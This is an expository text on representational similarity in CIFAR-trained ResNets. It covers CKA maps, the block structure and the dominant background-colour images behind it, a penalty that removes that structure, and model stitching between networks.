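The agreement also holds under some changes to the training recipe. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks with batch normalization, which reached 93.9% accuracy, to networks without it, which reached 91.5%. Their representations were similar and differed most at the last convolutional layer. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also had similar early layers to networks trained on CIFAR-100, but different later ones. So early layers match under a wider range of conditions, while later layers depend more on the classes the network has to separate.

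### Agreement between widths and depths

Nguyen and colleagues then compared networks of different shapes but similar accuracy. When neither network had a block structure, layers matched best at about the same relative depth. For example, if one network has 100 layers in its map and another has 300, layer 30 of the first should correspond roughly to layer 90 of the second. Wide and deep networks of equal accuracy make partly different mistakes, but their hidden layers can still line up.

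Kornblith and colleagues had found a similar pattern in networks with and without shortcuts. As they made the networks deeper, the new layers seemed to fit in between the old ones. The deeper network appears to spread roughly the same progression over more steps, rather than repeat the shallow network's computation in its first layers and then continue from there.

Part of this alignment follows from the design, however. All the CIFAR ResNets put about a third of their layers in each stage, so layers at the same relative depth also have the same grid size. Since layers in different stages differ even within a single network, it isn't surprising that the second stage of one network matches the second stage of another. Alignment within a stage is better evidence that both networks learned the same progression, because the blocks in a stage all have the same grid size.

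A wide network may also hold information that a narrow one lacks, even when their accuracy is nearly the same. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained two convolutional networks without shortcuts on CIFAR-10. One had 64 neurons in its last hidden layer and the other had 2,048, with the earlier layers scaled to match. Their accuracies were 83% and 82%. Gilboa and Gur-Ari then generated images to activate different directions in the last hidden layer. In the wide network, these images separated cars by colour and horses by whether they faced left or right, while the narrow network showed no grouping by car colour.

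They also tested whether the extra information was useful. They trained networks of different widths to sort CIFAR-100 images into three broad classes, such as aquatic mammals, then retrained only the last layer to recognize the narrower classes, such as beaver and dolphin. Accuracy on the broad classes didn't depend on width, but accuracy on the narrow ones rose with it. The experiment didn't use CKA or compare seeds, so it doesn't contradict the similarity maps. But linear CKA gives little weight to components that explain little of the variance. If a car's colour is one of these, two networks could match well on a similarity map even though only one of them represents it.

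### Where the block structure appears

As the ResNets get wider or deeper, a large bright square appears in the map that compares a single network's layers with each other. This square, called the block structure, covers a long run of almost consecutive layers, mostly in the last two stages, that have very high CKA with one another. Nguyen and colleagues show maps for five seeds of a deep network and five seeds of a wide one. Every map has the block structure, but its size and position vary.

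The table lists six shapes with their accuracy on CIFAR-10. The number of weights follows from the layer sizes.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy | Block structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 (1×) | 0.6 million | 93.8% | No |
| ResNet-44 (1×) | 0.7 million | 94.0% | No |
| ResNet-38 (2×) | 2.2 million | 95.1% | No |
| ResNet-110 (1×) | 1.7 million | 94.3% | Yes |
| ResNet-164 (1×) | 2.6 million | 94.4% | Yes |
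| ResNet-38 (10×) | 56 million | 95.7% | Yes |

The number of weights alone can't predict whether a network has the block structure. ResNet-110 (1×) has it with 1.7 million weights, while ResNet-38 (2×) lacks it with 2.2 million. For the same number of weights, depth seems to matter more than width. Accuracy doesn't predict the block structure either, since ResNet-38 (2×) is more accurate than both of the deep networks that have it.

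The amount of training data also matters. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, with the classes in equal proportions. As the data shrank, the block structure appeared in narrower and shallower networks that don't have it when trained on the full dataset. They computed all of these CKA maps on the full test set, so the change can't come from using fewer images in the calculation. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the block structure depends on a network's capacity relative to the training data, not on its absolute size.

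This experiment changes more than relative capacity, though, because a network trained on little data is also a much worse classifier. ResNet-56 (1×) is 94.2% accurate after training on all of CIFAR-10. With 6% of the data, or 3,000 images, it is 77.8% accurate, according to Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. But poor accuracy can't produce the block structure in general, since the wide networks that have it are among the most accurate.

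In the deep family, the block structure appeared only at greater depths on the full CIFAR-100 dataset than on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so the number of images can't explain the difference. Distinguishing 100 classes presumably uses more of a network's capacity than distinguishing ten, which would fit the relative capacity explanation, but only if "relative to the training data" includes how difficult the task is.

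Shortcuts, which carry each layer's signal forward unchanged, aren't necessary for a block structure in wide networks. Nguyen and colleagues removed them from the CIFAR-10 ResNets and trained the resulting networks at several widths, and the block structure still appeared in the wider ones. They couldn't run the same test on the deep family, because very deep networks perform badly without shortcuts, so shortcuts could still contribute to the block structure there.

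In the follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues also found the block structure on Patch Camelyon, a dataset of microscope images of tissue, in a ResNet-80 (1×) and a ResNet-26 (8×). They then examined how much it depends on the images used for the map. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still showed it on distorted CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-100 images, which belong to different classes but were collected in the same way. The maps of these networks looked very different on the tissue images. The same network can therefore have a block structure on one set of images and not on another.

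The choice of kernel also affects the maps for large networks. For ResNet-38 (1×), the maps looked much the same with linear CKA, CKA with an RBF kernel, and CKA with a kernel that compares only the directions of the activations. For ResNet-38 (10×) and ResNet-164 (1×), the maps differed significantly between kernels, and linear CKA produced the strongest blocks. Most of the earlier evidence that the kernel hardly matters comes from smaller networks.

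### What the layers in a block share

The first principal component accounts for a large share of the variance in the layers of a block structure, but only a small share in every layer of a network without one. The first component also stays nearly the same from one layer of the block to the next. Nguyen and colleagues mapped how closely the first components align for all pairs of layers, and the result resembled the CKA map.

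They then removed the first component from every layer and computed CKA on what remained. The bright square nearly disappeared, while the maps of smaller networks hardly changed. So the very high scores in a block structure mostly reflect one shared component, and the layers differ considerably in everything else.

Each layer in the block structure transforms its input nonlinearly but leaves the largest component almost unchanged, so the layers aren't copies of each other. If the block only passed its input along, its ReLUs might always be on or always off, which would make the layers act like linear maps. Nguyen and colleagues found that individual ReLUs inside the block structure were sometimes on and sometimes off, and that about the same proportion were active inside it as outside.

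### The block structure differs between seeds

Two networks with a block structure have similar-looking CKA maps, each with its own bright square, but the square disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues compared one network with the other. In both ResNet-38 (10×) and ResNet-164 (1×), layers inside the block structure had very low CKA with the layers of another seed, while layers outside it still showed some similarity. Layers inside a block structure also didn't resemble those of a network with a different shape, even when the two networks had similar accuracy.

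A shift in the block's position can't explain this. The block may start later in one seed than in another, but the map compares every layer of one network with every layer of the other. If the two blocks held the same representation in different places, a bright rectangle would appear away from the diagonal.

It would be wrong, however, to conclude that the layers have nothing in common. When one component dominates both layers, CKA measures little besides the alignment of those two components. For example, suppose that each layer has one component with variance 90 and ten components with variance 1. If the ten small components match perfectly but the large ones are unrelated, CKA is

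10 × (1 × 1) / (90² + 10 × 1²) = 10/8,110 ≈ 0.001

The layers share ten of their eleven components, yet their score is almost zero. The low scores therefore show that the dominant component differs between seeds, which the follow-up traces to a few images with very large activations. They don't show whether the rest of the representation, including the part the network needs for classification, also differs.

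### Linear probes and deleted blocks

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer, with the network left unchanged. Its accuracy measures how well it can separate the classes at that layer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of several ResNets. In networks without a block structure, accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the last. In networks with one, accuracy rose until the block structure began and hardly improved inside it.

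They also trained separate probes on the activations just before and just after each addition. They conclude from the difference between the two that the shortcuts help preserve the representation through the block structure.

Kornblith and colleagues had already seen a similar plateau in a network without shortcuts. Their starting network, Plain-10, had an accuracy of 93.9% on CIFAR-10. When they made it about two, four and eight times as deep, accuracy rose to 94.8% with 18 layers, then fell to 93.7% with 34 and 91.3% with 66.

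In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and probe accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point. The extra layers hurt accuracy, since this network was the least accurate of the four. The block structure in ResNets is less harmful. ResNet-164 (1×) has one but is still slightly more accurate than any shallower network in the deep family.

If the layers in a block structure contribute so little, it should be possible to remove some of them. This is easy in a ResNet, because deleting a block's f(x) and keeping the shortcut passes x to the next block unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues deleted blocks one at a time, working backwards from the end of each stage and measuring test accuracy each time. Deleting blocks from the middle stage had little effect in networks with a block structure but clearly lowered accuracy in networks without one. The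 results also varied between networks of the same shape trained from different seeds, and the size of the loss seemed to depend on how large and distinct the block structure was.

The deletion test is stronger evidence of redundancy than CKA. High CKA within a block shows only that the largest component stays the same. The layers could still make important changes to smaller components, in which case deleting them should reduce accuracy. The probes can also miss what a layer contributes, because they only detect information that a linear classifier can use immediately. A layer could prepare features for a later layer without improving its own probe's accuracy. The deletion test would detect this too, because the later layers would lose those features.

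Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the block structure could be a sign of redundant parts in a network's design, and a guide to making the network smaller. In a 2021 summary of the work for Google, they add that the layers in the block structure may not refine the representation as efficiently as expected. The accuracies in the 2020 paper are consistent with this. At 10× width, the 14-layer network reached 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and the 38-layer network reached 95.7%. On CIFAR-100, the additional 24 layers raised accuracy only from 80.2% to 80.5%.

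These layers are redundant only in the sense that the network can classify the test images about as well without them. The test doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar images or how useful the features are for another task. It also applies to one network at a time, and the redundant layers of networks trained from two seeds can still hold quite different representations. The redundancy makes disagreement between seeds inside the block structure less worrying for accuracy, but anyone interpreting a layer there still has to expect its largest component to be specific to one training run.

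### Why wider networks agreed more in an earlier study

The low scores between wide ResNets seem to contradict Kornblith and colleagues' 2019 findings. They trained ten networks from different random starts at each of several widths and computed CKA between corresponding layers on the CIFAR-10 test images. CKA approached 1 as width increased, and early layers reached high scores at smaller widths than later layers did. Narrow networks were generally more similar to other networks of the same width than to the widest ones. Morcos and others had already reported in 2018 that similarity increases with width.

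Kornblith and colleagues also found that the first principal components agree between random initializations. They projected the test images onto the first two components of an intermediate layer in one network and of the corresponding layer in another, and the images were arranged similarly. In the large ResNets, by contrast, the first component is what differs between seeds.

Both studies used CIFAR-10, so the training data can't explain the conflict, but their networks were very different. The networks in Kornblith and colleagues' width experiment have eight convolutional layers, all with the same number of channels, and no shortcuts. ResNet-38 (10×) has more than four times as many layers, and its channels increase from 160 to 640.

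The combination of width and depth most plausibly explains the conflict. Extra channels make seeds more alike in a shallow network, but in a network with many more layers they eventually produce a block structure, and linear CKA then measures mainly that structure's dominant component. Width alone doesn't explain the conflict, since similarity kept rising as the eight-layer networks got wider. The lack of shortcuts is probably not the decisive difference either, because the block structure also appeared in wide ResNets after Nguyen and colleagues removed the shortcuts. Neither study deepened the wide eight-layer networks step by step, which would test this explanation directly.

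The two studies also calculated CKA differently. Kornblith and colleagues used the ordinary HSIC formula, whose bias grows with width, while Nguyen and colleagues used the unbiased estimator. With 10,000 images and a 32×32 grid, going from 16 to 64 channels would raise the ordinary formula's score for two unrelated random layers from about 0.62 to 0.87. The effect should be smaller in real networks, but some of the rise in similarity with width in the 2019 study may come from this bias. Repeating the study with the unbiased estimator would show how much.

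The disagreement about first components is easier to resolve, because the two studies compared different kinds of component and their results can both be right. In most networks, the first component is only somewhat larger than the next few and reflects differences across the whole set of images. Inside a block structure, it is far larger than the rest and depends on a small number of images.

The two studies don't conflict for ResNets of moderate size, since both found that corresponding layers are similar between seeds. They disagree only about very large networks, where the ResNet results are more relevant to ResNets than a trend observed in eight-layer networks.

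### Evidence beyond CIFAR

All the similarity maps in the 2020 paper come from networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Nguyen and colleagues also trained ResNets on ImageNet, but used them to compare predictions. In the follow-up, they limit their claims mainly to large networks trained on relatively small datasets, and say they chose datasets on which ResNets of reasonable size easily develop a block structure.

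ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and 1,000 classes instead of ten. If the block structure depends on capacity relative to the task, a ResNet of ordinary size should be less likely to develop it on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 results also suggest this, since the block structure appeared only at greater depths than on CIFAR-10.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compares ResNets with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M, a dataset several hundred times the size of ImageNet's usual training set, and some on ImageNet. In CKA maps of single networks, the transformers had similar representations from the early layers to the late ones, while the ResNets had much lower similarity between early and late layers.

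This fits the expectation that large datasets keep ResNet layers distinct, but it doesn't rule out a block structure. On CIFAR, the block structure lies mostly in the last two stages, so a network can have a block structure and still show low similarity between its first and last layers. These maps also compare layers within one network. We would need the same kind of map between copies trained from different seeds to find out whether the agreement between small CIFAR ResNets extends to ImageNet.

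## Why the block structure differs from seed to seed

The layers within a block structure share a first principal component, but this component differs between networks trained from different seeds. In their 2022 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues trace both facts to a small number of images that produce very large activations. These images determine the first component, and networks trained from different seeds respond strongly to different images.

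### The images behind the first component

To find out what the shared component represents, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far each test image lies along it. In networks without a block structure, the distribution of values had a single peak, and the most extreme images changed from layer to layer. In networks with a block structure, the images split into a large group with small values and a few images with values orders of magnitude larger than the median. They call these images dominant datapoints.

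The same images dominated throughout the block, for example at both layer 250 and layer 500 of a ResNet-164 (1×). This explains why the layers share a first component, since the component's pattern across images hardly changes if the same few images stand out in every layer.

The dominant images also look alike. In one ResNet-164 (1×), they all had blue backgrounds of varying shades, while in another that differed only in its seed, they had white backgrounds. Networks trained on Patch Camelyon's tissue images also responded to simple properties, such as clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

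Nguyen and colleagues then tracked the norm of each dominant image's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares) through the network. In the layers of the block structure, the dominant images had much larger norms than the median image in the same batch. Across images, the norm also rose with distance along the first component, so the large activations of different dominant images must point in similar directions.

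During training, a network learns to respond very strongly to a simple property, such as a blue background. Images with that property get large activations that all point in the same direction, which becomes the first principal component of the activations. Many layers preserve this component, so CKA between them is high. A network trained from another seed responds to a different property, such as a white background, so its first principal component is determined by different images and CKA between the two networks is low.

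Shortcuts probably help pass the component on, since a large activation survives unless a block cancels it, but wide networks can pass it on without shortcuts. The follow-up doesn't explain why large networks develop such extreme responses. Backgrounds may be good candidates for triggering these responses because they cover so much of the image. A filter that responds to blue will respond at almost every position in a clear sky, and all these activations add to the norm.

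### Ten images in a thousand

A small example shows how so few images can have such a large effect. Suppose a layer processes 1,000 images. For 990 of them, the activations have norm 1 and spread evenly over 99 directions, averaging out to zero. The other ten have norm 30 and all point in one further direction. The squared norms add up to

990 × 1² + 10 × 30² = 9,990

Centering subtracts the mean activation, which is 10 × 30/1,000 = 0.3 in the direction of the ten images. This lowers the total by 1,000 × 0.3² = 90, to 9,900. Of this, 8,910 lies in that direction, so 1% of the images give the first component 90% of the variance.

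Now take a second layer of the same network, in which the same ten images stand out in the same way. Even if the two layers arrange the other 990 images in completely unrelated ways, their CKA is

8,910² / (8,910² + 99 × 10²) ≈ 0.9999

In a network trained from another seed, a different ten images might stand out. The squared alignment between the two networks' first components is then about 0.0001, and CKA is close to zero however similarly the networks represent the remaining images. Even if the two sets share five images, CKA is only about 0.24.

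The size of the effect depends on both the norm and the direction of the ten images.

| The ten images | First component's share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Norm 30, all in the same direction | 90% |
| Norm 10, all in the same direction | 50% |
| Norm 30, in ten unrelated directions | 9% |
| Left out of the analysis | 1% |

The share rises steeply with the norm because variance depends on the square of the norm. If the ten images point in unrelated directions, they still account for most of the variance, but that variance is spread over ten components and none of them dominates.

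### Testing the explanation

If the dominant images cause the block structure, it should disappear without them. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the test images by how far they lay along the first component at layer 300 of ResNet-164 (1×), removed the highest-ranked ones and recomputed the similarity maps. Without the top 10%, the block structure disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and the first component explained much less of the variance. In one run, removing the top 1% (100 of the 10,000 test images) was enough to make the block structure disappear.

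Some weakening was inevitable, since leaving out the images that lie furthest along a component always reduces its variance. The test does show how few images a whole block can depend on. But Nguyen and colleagues left out these images only when they computed the maps, after the networks had trained on the full dataset, so the result doesn't show that a network trained without blue backgrounds would have no block structure.

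These maps also compare each network only with itself. To compare seeds, it would be more useful to map one network against another with the dominant images of both left out. High scores would mean the seeds differ mainly in their response to a few images, while low scores would mean they differ on the remaining images too. The follow-up doesn't include this comparison.

Images with blue backgrounds also tend to show similar objects, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the background colour itself causes the large activations. They filled an entire image with the colour of a dominant image's top-left pixel. In the network that responded to blue backgrounds, the solid blue image produced even larger activations than the original photograph, while a solid white image produced much smaller ones. The network that responded to white backgrounds did the opposite, and solid green had no strong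 effect on either. The method also worked with a pink image in a network trained on Patch Camelyon. The colour is therefore enough without any object in the image, and the response is specific to the colour that the network's own dominant images share.

The dominant images also explain why the choice of kernel matters so much for large networks. Suppose two dominant images have activations that point in the same direction, with norms of 20 and 40. Linear CKA takes the dot product of the activations, which gives a similarity of 800, far more than for any pair of ordinary images. A cosine kernel ignores the norms and gives a similarity of 1. An RBF kernel depends on the distance between the activations, which is 20, so their similarity is close to 0 unless the kernel is very wide. Linear CKA therefore produces the strongest blocks, though Nguyen and colleagues found that the large blocks disappeared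 with all three kernels when they left out the dominant images.

The number of dominant images varies between networks. In one random batch of 128 test images, 14 (about 11%) were dominant in a ResNet-38 (10×) but only two in a ResNet-164 (1×). Because 11% is more than the 10% of images they had left out, Nguyen and colleagues also tried leaving out 20% for the wide network, and the maps looked only slightly different.

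The results on shifted test data also fit this explanation. Photographs in CIFAR-100 often have the same kinds of background as those in CIFAR-10, such as blue sky, so the block structure persists on them. Microscope images of tissue, which gave very different maps, probably have few such backgrounds. A low score between two seeds may therefore depend partly on how many of the test images have these backgrounds.

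### How the block structure changes during training

Nguyen and colleagues found that the first component in a ResNet-110 (1×) began to explain most of the variance at around step 30 of training. At 128 images per step, the network had by then seen only about 3,840 images, less than a tenth of one pass through the training data.

The similarity map also settles early. In this network, it had some structure after one pass through the data and changed little from the 20th pass to the 300th. In a second ResNet-110 (1×), trained from another seed, the map took slightly longer to settle. A ResNet-164 (1×) and a ResNet-38 (10×) both had a block structure by the tenth pass.

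But the content of the block keeps changing after the map has settled. Nguyen and colleagues compared each network with earlier versions of itself and found that the layers in the block structure had low similarity to their final state, especially in the first half of training. The set of dominant images also changed considerably over the same period. A map of one network can't show this, because it only measures how similar the layers are to each other at that moment. If images with white backgrounds replace images with blue backgrounds as the dominant ones in every layer at once, the map still shows the same bright square.

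The changes can also come late in training. Nguyen and colleagues followed one image that was dominant in a ResNet-164 (1×) at the end of training. Its activations were small at the start and dropped sharply again at passes 120 and 240. At those points, the whole network was also not very similar to its final version. In a ResNet-38 (10×), a similar image didn't produce large activations until about pass 90.

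This makes the low scores between seeds less surprising. Within a single training run, the representations inside the block structure can change greatly over 60 passes. If the preferred background can change within a run, there is little reason to expect two separate runs to end with the same one.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the differences between seeds also begin near the start of training. They attribute these differences to both the initial weights and the batches of images the network receives throughout training. The early differences fit Kwok and colleagues' finding that small changes to the weights matter most early on. But the dominant images continue to change, so the first few steps don't determine which images dominate at the end of training.

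### Training without a block structure

If the block structure comes from an oversized first component, limiting that component during training should prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = α · max(λ / ‖X‖² − 0.2, 0)

Here X is the centered matrix of a layer's activations for one batch, ‖X‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and λ is the part of that sum that lies along the first component, so λ/‖X‖² is the first component's share of the variance. The penalty is zero up to a share of 20%, a threshold based on networks without a block structure, and above that it is α times the excess. In the example with ten large images, the share is 90% and the penalty is 0.7α. The strength α was 0.1, 1 or 10, depending on which worked best.

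Computing principal components exactly at every step would be slow, so they estimated λ by power iteration. This method starts with a guess at the direction of the first component and multiplies it by XᵀX, which stretches it most along the directions of large variance. The length of the result is the estimate of λ, and its direction is the next guess. One multiplication per training step is enough, because each step continues from the previous guess. To save time, they applied the penalty only to ReLU layers from the second stage onwards, where the block structure usually appears.

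The penalty eliminated the block structure without lowering accuracy. The table shows half of the 14 comparisons.

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 (1×) | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 (1×) | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 (1×) | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 95.7% | 95.9% |
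| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 (1×) | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 80.5% | 81.1% |

Accuracy was higher with the penalty in all 14 cases. The gains were 0.1 to 0.2 points on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, 0.6 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100, and 0.7 to 1.4 on the small subset of CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues warn against crediting these gains to the loss of the block structure, since any change to training can have other effects. The penalty also gave them one more setting to tune. Still, the results are good evidence that a network doesn't need a block structure to be accurate.

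Colour augmentation targets the background colours instead of the component. During training, Nguyen and colleagues randomly dropped colour channels and varied the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so that a particular shade of blue was no longer a reliable signal. This greatly reduced the block structure. Unlike leaving images out of the analysis, augmentation changes what the network learns, so the result is better evidence that colour contributes to the block structure. But augmentation also makes the training data more varied, and that alone might weaken the block structure, which depends on a network's capacity relative to its data.

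Some methods unrelated to colour had similar effects. Shake-Shake regularization gives each residual block several branches and mixes them in random proportions during training. It eliminated the block structure at every network size tested. Transfer learning, which starts from the weights of a network already trained on other data, reduced the block structure but didn't remove it from the largest network. Training with batches of 16 images instead of 128 also reduced it, particularly in deep networks.

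It matters more here whether these methods make networks trained from different seeds learn similar representations. Nguyen and colleagues say in their conclusion that several do, including colour augmentation, but they show maps between seeds for only three of the methods.

| Change to training | Effect on the block structure | Maps between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| First-component penalty | Eliminated | More similar |
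| Shake-Shake | Eliminated | More similar |
| Transfer learning | Reduced | More similar |
| Colour augmentation | Reduced | Not shown |
| Batches of 16 images | Reduced | Not shown |

The penalty gives the most useful result of the three. Once it stopped any single component from dominating, corresponding layers became more similar across seeds, even though the penalty doesn't favour any particular image or colour or push two networks towards the same representation. This suggests that large ResNets can learn much the same features from different seeds, and that in ordinary training a dominant component keeps CKA from detecting this agreement. It isn't proof, because the penalty may also have changed the rest of the representation.

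The transfer learning result is weaker evidence. Two runs that start from the same pretrained weights have much in common before training, and that could explain their similarity whether or not they have a block structure.

### Other research on outlier images

Research on how networks train may explain the large activations. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023), Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and looked for the training images whose loss changed most from one step to the next. These images formed pairs of small groups, and the two groups in each pair shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels. For example, one group showed planes against the sky, and the other showed different objects against the sky. If the network relies more on sky to predict "plane", its loss falls for the first group and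 rises for the second. The paper calls such features opposing signals.

They argue that a network amplifies these features because they are useful early on. A new network can't yet distinguish a bird from a plane, but it can detect a blue background, which rules out many classes. To test this, they passed a solid sky-coloured image through the ResNet-18 at different points in training. The norm of the image's features grew rapidly at first and then slowly declined as the network learned to use other information. They found similar patterns for solid red, green, white and black images, and for a photograph of mostly grass.

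Rosenfeld and Risteski's outliers closely resemble the dominant images, since both studies found that plain backgrounds produce unusually large activations. Different architectures and training settings also led to different groups of outliers in a different order, as expected if small details of training affect which images stand out. But Rosenfeld and Risteski didn't study the block structure. They identified outliers by changes in the loss on training images, while Nguyen and colleagues identified dominant images by the activations of test images. The two methods may not select the same images, and running both on one ResNet-164 would show how much the selections overlap.

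In the ResNet-18, the response to the sky faded during training, while in the large ResNets a few images still dominate at the end. When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a VGG-11, a convolutional network without shortcuts, with a very small learning rate, the features kept growing instead of fading. They argue that larger steps make the network overshoot, relying on the feature first too much and then too little, and that the resulting errors train it to rely on the feature less. The noisier steps of small-batch training might have a similar effect, which would help explain why batches of 16 weaken the block structure, but neither study tests this.

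Size alone may not make outliers influential. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained small fully connected networks to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10. They created 50 artificial outliers by moving images away from the average of the opposite class, all along the same line. These outliers came to dominate the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply. When the researchers instead moved the images the same distance in random directions, the images' influence along the sharpest direction fell about tenfold.

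This result concerns the weights, so it isn't direct evidence about the principal components of activations. But it parallels the example with ten large images, where the first component's share fell from 90% to 9% once the images pointed in unrelated directions. In both cases, a small group of images has a large effect only if they act in the same direction. A shared background colour is one simple way for images of different objects to do that.

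### Overfitting or signal

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the block structure reflects real properties of the dataset, such as background colour, rather than overfitting to accidental details of the training data. The differences between seeds might suggest overfitting, because earlier research had linked inconsistent representations to poor generalization.

The dominant images come from the test set, so the large activations they produce can't come from memorizing them. Images of a single solid colour produce the same large activations, even though no training photograph looks like that. Background colour also carries some information about the class. Rosenfeld and Risteski point out that a bright blue sky appears most often behind planes in CIFAR-10, although it doesn't make something a plane.

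A network can still give a real signal far more weight than is useful. If blue backgrounds were essential for classification, a network that responds mainly to white ones should do worse, yet networks trained from different seeds reach nearly the same accuracy. The penalty also removes the dominant component without hurting performance, and it helps most on CIFAR-100 and on small training sets, where overfitting is usually a greater problem. These gains have other possible explanations, but they make it hard to argue that the extreme response is useful.

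The most plausible reading combines the two views. The network detects a real property of the images, but the training run determines which property it exaggerates and by how much. It is unclear how much the final classification relies on the exaggerated component. A direct test would remove that component from the activations inside the block, run the later layers on what remains, and measure the change in accuracy.

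## How layers of two networks are joined

CKA compares activations without passing them on to later layers, so it can't show whether one network could use another's representation. Stitching tests this directly. *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015) introduced stitching and called the combined convolutional neural networks "Franken-CNNs".

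### The procedure

The bottom model supplies the early layers and the top model supplies the late ones. To stitch two trained ResNets, researchers

1. freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change;
2. cut each network between two residual blocks, keeping the bottom model's layers before the cut and the top model's layers after it;
3. insert a stitching layer, a small map from the bottom model's channels to the top model's;
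4. fit the stitching layer on the training images;
5. measure the combined network's error on the test images.

Each cut needs a separate stitching layer for each direction. Comparing two ResNet-18s after each of their eight blocks, once with each network as the bottom model, therefore takes 16 fits. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), a single fit for a ResNet-20 generally took less than 15 minutes on a graphics card.

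Between two blocks, the whole signal passes through one set of channels. Inside a block, the shortcut carries the block's input around the cut, so a map placed there would handle only part of the signal. Csiszárik and colleagues also tried cuts inside blocks and got very similar results, but found them harder to interpret.

The map is essential. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two networks without one, the error on ImageNet was over 99%, about the same as guessing among the 1,000 classes. Csiszárik and colleagues did the same with pairs of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the outputs with the top model's own. The average cross-entropy, a loss that is especially high for confident mistakes, was 4.69, which is worse than the ln 10 (about 2.30) that comes from giving all ten classes equal probability. We would expect this if networks trained from different seeds have their channels in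 different orders.

### The stitching penalty

Let A be the top model, A₍>ℓ₎ its layers after layer ℓ, and r the bottom model's early layers. If S is the family of maps allowed as stitching layers, the best loss that stitching can achieve is

loss_ℓ(r; A) = min over s in S of loss(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r)

The symbol ∘ means that each function takes the output of the one to its right, so the image goes through r, then s, then the rest of A. The stitching penalty is the difference from the top model's own loss:

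penalty = loss_ℓ(r; A) − loss(A)

With test error as the loss, the penalty is in percentage points. Suppose the top model misclassifies 5.0% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the stitched network misclassifies 5.8%. The penalty is 0.8 points, or 80 more mistakes. If a better bottom model brought the stitched error down to 4.6%, the penalty would be −0.4 points, and the borrowed layers would be an improvement on the top model's own. (Bansal and colleagues write in their definition that a non-negative penalty means the borrowed layers are at least as good. This looks like a slip, since they treat negative penalties as improvements in their experiments.)

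The penalty is the stitched network's error minus the top model's error, so it doesn't depend on the bottom model's error. If the bottom model has 8% error, the top model 5% and the stitched network 6%, the penalty is one percentage point, even though the stitched network is more accurate than the bottom model.

Some papers instead report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the top model's. Csiszárik and colleagues' ResNet-20s averaged 91.95% accuracy, so a relative accuracy of 99% corresponds to a penalty of about 0.9 points.

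The original experiments show how the penalty can depend on where the networks are cut. Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, as the top model. Its error on ImageNet was 43% before joining. One bottom model was also trained on ImageNet and another on Places, a collection of scene photographs.

| Cut after | Bottom model trained on ImageNet: error (penalty) | Bottom model trained on Places: error (penalty) |
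|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% (0) | 43% (0) |
| Layer 2 | 46% (3) | 47% (4) |
| Layer 3 | 46% (3) | 50% (7) |
| Layer 4 | 46% (3) | 54% (11) |
| Layer 5 | 50% (7) | 65% (22) |

The early layers were interchangeable even between networks trained for different tasks, while the later ones were more specialized. These networks have no shortcuts, and the two bottom models differ from AlexNet in both design and random start, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

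Researchers may not reach the minimum in the formula, because they find one good map on the training images and a better one may exist. A low measured penalty therefore shows that a suitable map exists, but a high penalty could mean either that the networks are incompatible or that the fit failed.

### How small the map is

Bansal and colleagues' stitching layer has three parts: a batch normalization, a 1×1 convolution and another batch normalization. The 1×1 convolution does the main work. At each position of the grid, it computes every output channel as a weighted sum of the input channels at that position:

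zⱼ = Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ xᵢ + bⱼ

The weights M and the constants b are the same at every position. For two networks that differ only in the order of their channels, M would contain a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The batch normalizations make training easier but don't allow any additional maps, since the convolution could also rescale and shift each channel.

A map from C₁ to C₂ channels has C₁ × C₂ convolution weights. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights in all.

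| Stage of ResNet-18 | Channels | Convolution weights in the map | Share of the network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4,096 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 128 | 16,384 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 256 | 65,536 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 512 | 262,144 | 2.3% |

Even the largest map has only a ninth of the weights of an ordinary 3×3 convolution in the same stage. Doubling the width of both networks quadruples the size of the map but also roughly quadruples the size of the networks, so their ratio hardly changes. Joining networks of different widths only makes the map rectangular. If their grids differ in size, one grid must also be resized.

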